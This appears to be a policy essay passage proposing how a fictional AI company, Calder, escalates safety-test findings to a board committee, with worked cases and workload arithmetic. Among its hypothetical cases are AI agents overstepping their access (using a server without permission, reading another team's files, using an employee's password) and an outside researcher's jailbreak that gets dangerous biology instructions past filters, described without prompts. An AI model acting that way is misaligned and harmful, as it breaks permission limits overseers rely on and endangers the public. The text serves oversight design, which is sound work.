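Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in the first year, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Two-thirds caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. The authorities take this as a sign that firms contained their incidents well, but it could also mean that the cut-offs are low. Even with numerical cut-offs, one firm applied the criteria differently from all the others for so long that it inflated the total for its whole sector.

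### A rule for Calder

Gomez and colleagues borrowed from both systems for their procedure on international responses. Calder, the invented AI company, could do the same to decide which findings its safety team must send to a safety committee of the board. The details below are only an illustration.

Five kinds of event always go up, within 24 hours of anyone on the staff noticing them:

- Someone steals a model's weights.
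- A model gets into a computer system outside Calder without permission.
- A model gives a real user specific help with a weapon that could kill many people.
- Someone falsifies or hides a test result, or tells staff to do so.
- Calder can no longer rule out a capability that it had told the board it had ruled out.

Calder also tells a government agency about the first three within the same 24 hours, whether or not a law requires it.

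A test score at or above a warning line must be escalated unless the safety team shows that the measurement was faulty, for example because the questions had leaked. The team can't hold back a score by arguing that it fits the trend. The line stops applying once two successive models have crossed it, and by then Calder must have a harder test ready.

For any other finding, the safety team answers four questions, and two yeses send it up:

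1. Has the ability or behaviour changed much faster than it did over the last few models?
2. Would another reasonable choice of scoring, tools or number of attempts put the result on the other side of a line?
3. Has anyone who has seen the evidence, inside or outside Calder, asked for the finding to go higher?
4. Could someone outside Calder come to harm before the committee's next regular meeting?

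The answers can only raise a finding. Four noes don't cancel the numerical presumption or take an event off the list.

Findings that are not escalated go into a register, which someone outside the testing teams reviews every month. If three entries within six months involve the same system or seem to have the same cause, they are escalated together as one finding.

The safety team has five working days from the first result to answer the questions. If it misses that deadline, the finding is escalated unsorted. The first note to the committee can be a single paragraph, with a fuller account two weeks later. The note should mention anyone outside the company who could use the information, such as a government agency.

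Whoever holds a finding back must write down why and what would change the decision. Someone with no stake in the release date then signs that record. To keep this manageable, testers first discard results caused by a plain mistake, such as a broken marking script, and record the mistake in one line.

### Five findings

Suppose Calder has five findings in one spring. The middle columns of the table show what would probably happen if the company relied only on cut-offs or only on the judgement of whoever was in charge.

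| Finding | A number alone | Judgement alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 49 on a hacking test with a warning line at 50 | Stays down | Depends on who decides | Goes up on two yeses |
| A trial that neither shows nor rules out a dangerous effect | Stays down | Depends on who decides | Goes up as a listed event |
| A third short lapse in containment | Stays down | Probably stays down | Goes up through the register |
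| A jump from 78 to 97 on an old chemistry test | Goes up | Probably stays down | Stays down, with a written reason |
| An outside report that staff can't reproduce | Stays down | Probably stays down | Goes up on two yeses |

The hacking test consists of 100 practice break-ins. The last three models managed 16, 19 and 23 of them, and the new one manages 49. Its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 39 to 59 per cent. The tester allowed only one attempt at each task, but a real attacker would certainly try again, and with three attempts the model succeeds at 63. The answer to the first two questions is therefore yes. A cautious manager might have escalated the score for the same reasons, but one who wanted to protect a launch could have called it a pass. If the earlier scores had been 40, 43 and 46, only the second answer would have been yes, and the finding would have gone into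 the register.

In the trial, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a chemical weapon. Fifteen of 60 succeed with the model and nine of 60 without it, a rise of ten percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 24. Calder had decided beforehand that a rise of 20 points would be dangerous, and had told the board that a trial of its previous model had ruled out a rise that large. A rule based on statistical significance would keep the new result from the directors. They would go on believing that Calder had evidence ruling out a dangerous rise, when it no longer did.

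The containment lapses happened in January, March and May. One agent used a software server without permission for 12 minutes, another read a different team's files for 20 minutes, and a third used an employee's password to look at a log for 35 minutes. Each lapse was shorter than Calder's one-hour cut-off for reporting, and a different engineer fixed each one, so none of the engineers had reason to be alarmed. All three agents had gone through the same badly configured gateway, so the register lists the lapses together, and the note to the committee grades the flaw by the harm it could allow, as an auditor would. This works only if someone notices the shared gateway. An engineer who recorded the causes as "wrong folder setting" and "old password" would have hidden it without meaning to, so the register groups entries by system as well as by cause.

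Calder's last three models all passed the chemistry test easily, so the test's warning line has lapsed. The jump to 97 means the answer to the first question is yes, but on the harder replacement test the new model scores 23 and the old one 21. Nobody has asked for the finding to go higher. The safety team holds it back and writes that it will look again if the score on the harder test rises by ten points. An experienced tester would have made the same decision in a minute, so here the combined rule mostly adds paperwork. But a rule based on the score alone would have alerted the committee for the fourth time in a row about a test that is no longer informative.

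In the outside report, a researcher says she got Calder's released model to give dangerous biology instructions despite its filters. She sends transcripts and asks the company to warn its directors. Staff fail to reproduce the result in 200 attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, and they may not be using her method correctly. She has seen the evidence and wants it to go higher, and the public is already using the model, so the answers to the third and fourth questions are yes. The note should add that other companies' filters may have the same weakness, which a government agency could check. If she had sent no transcripts, her report would have gone into the register until she sent some or somebody else reported something similar, because otherwise anyone could reach the committee just by sending an email.

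A drawback of requiring two yeses is that an employee who is alone in thinking a finding serious may get only one. Employees therefore need a separate way to reach the directors, such as the one California's law requires for reports of catastrophic danger.

### How much the committee would have to read

Invented cases can show how the parts of a rule work, but not how often the rule would be right. A rough calculation at least shows what the committee's workload depends on.

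Calder's testers record 300 odd results a month, or 3,600 a year, of which 36 matter. Suppose their first check discards nine in ten of the trivial results and none of the serious ones. That leaves about 392 findings, 9.2 per cent of them serious. Let *N* be the number of findings, *s* the share that are serious, *d* the detection rate (the share of serious findings that go up) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of trivial findings that go up). Then:

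reports per year = *N* × [*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*]

share of reports that matter = *s* × *d* / [*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*]

The values of *d* and *f* depend on how many yeses Calder requires. Suppose each question gets a yes for 60 per cent of serious findings and 10 per cent of trivial ones, independently of the other questions. If Calder requires at least two yeses, a serious finding has an 82 per cent chance of qualifying and a trivial one 5.2 per cent. The committee then gets 392 × (0.092 × 0.82 + 0.908 × 0.052), or about 48 reports a year.

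| Yeses required | Reports a year | Serious findings missed, out of 36 | Share of reports that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 158 | 1 | 22% |
| Two | 48 | 6 | 61% |
| Three | 18 | 19 | 93% |

If a finding needed two yeses to be reported, the committee would read four reports a month and could spend half an hour on each in a two-hour meeting. If it needed three, nearly all the reports would matter, but more than half of the serious findings would never reach the committee. A committee that judged the system by the quality of the reports it received would probably prefer requiring three, even though that is the worst version.

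Some of the six findings that the questions miss would still be reported through the list, the warning lines or the register. Those routes would also add perhaps one or two reports a month. A single note about a possible catastrophe is almost always worth the effort, so the only good reason to require two "yes" answers is that the committee has limited time.

The 61 per cent figure is probably too high, because the trivial results that survive the first check will be the strangest ones, and a strange result tends to get several yeses at once. If the false-alarm rate were three times as high, the committee would get about 85 reports a year and roughly a third would matter, similar to what Edelstein and colleagues found for outbreaks. Without the first check, even the original false-alarm rate would produce 216 reports a year, and only 14 per cent would matter.

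### Objections to the rule

Committee members may stop reading carefully if two-thirds of the reports turn out to be nothing. Unlike WHO, directors have no staff to sort through false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues thought a high false-alarm rate acceptable for outbreaks as long as the number of reports stayed low, and suggested tightening the vaguest questions if it rose. Calder could do the same. Each quarter the committee would mark the reports it didn't need, and the safety team would look for the question that had let most of them through. The marks need care, because a near miss often looks like a waste of time to people who know nothing happened. The five listed events should stay on the list however rarely they turn out to matter.

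A tester who knows that every odd result means more forms may also look less hard for odd results. The best protection is to show the committee the results alongside a list of the planned tests, with the ones the team never ran marked. Calder should also watch the register. If the testers usually record 300 odd results a month and record 120 in the month before a launch, someone should ask why. Outside testers help too, since they don't have to fill in Calder's forms. These measures only partly answer the objection, because a rule can't make testers curious about odd results.

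Company lawyers will dislike the written reasons. If a model later helps someone hurt people, the victims' lawyers will ask for the register, and a signed page explaining why staff kept a warning from the directors could be very damaging. But having no records can be worse. The shareholders who sued Blue Bell's directors relied on minutes that didn't mention the listeria warnings. An honest reason written on the day of the decision is also the best evidence of good faith, which can excuse a mistaken public statement under California's law. The register will still hurt a company that made an indefensible decision, but that is a poor reason not to keep one. Lawmakers could ease companies' fears by protecting reports of near misses, which aviation investigates on a no-blame principle, as Gomez and colleagues note.

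Calder's lawyers might instead ask to approve each note before it goes to the committee. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed the national offices that report outbreaks to WHO. Nearly nine in ten thought the 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify anyone, which caused delays. Calder's lawyers should get each note when the committee does, but should not be able to hold it back.

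More readers also mean more chances of a leak. In the same survey, 28 per cent of the offices worried that contacting WHO early would attract needless media attention. The regulations partly allow for this, since WHO generally may not share a country's early report with other countries until it declares an emergency or another exception applies. A company can go further by separating the conclusion from the method. The committee needs to know that a researcher may have got past the biology filters, that staff have failed to reproduce it in 200 attempts, and when they will know more. It doesn't need her prompts, which can stay on a secure system where a director may view them with an expert. A leaked note would embarrass Calder and might lower its share price, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to get past the filters.
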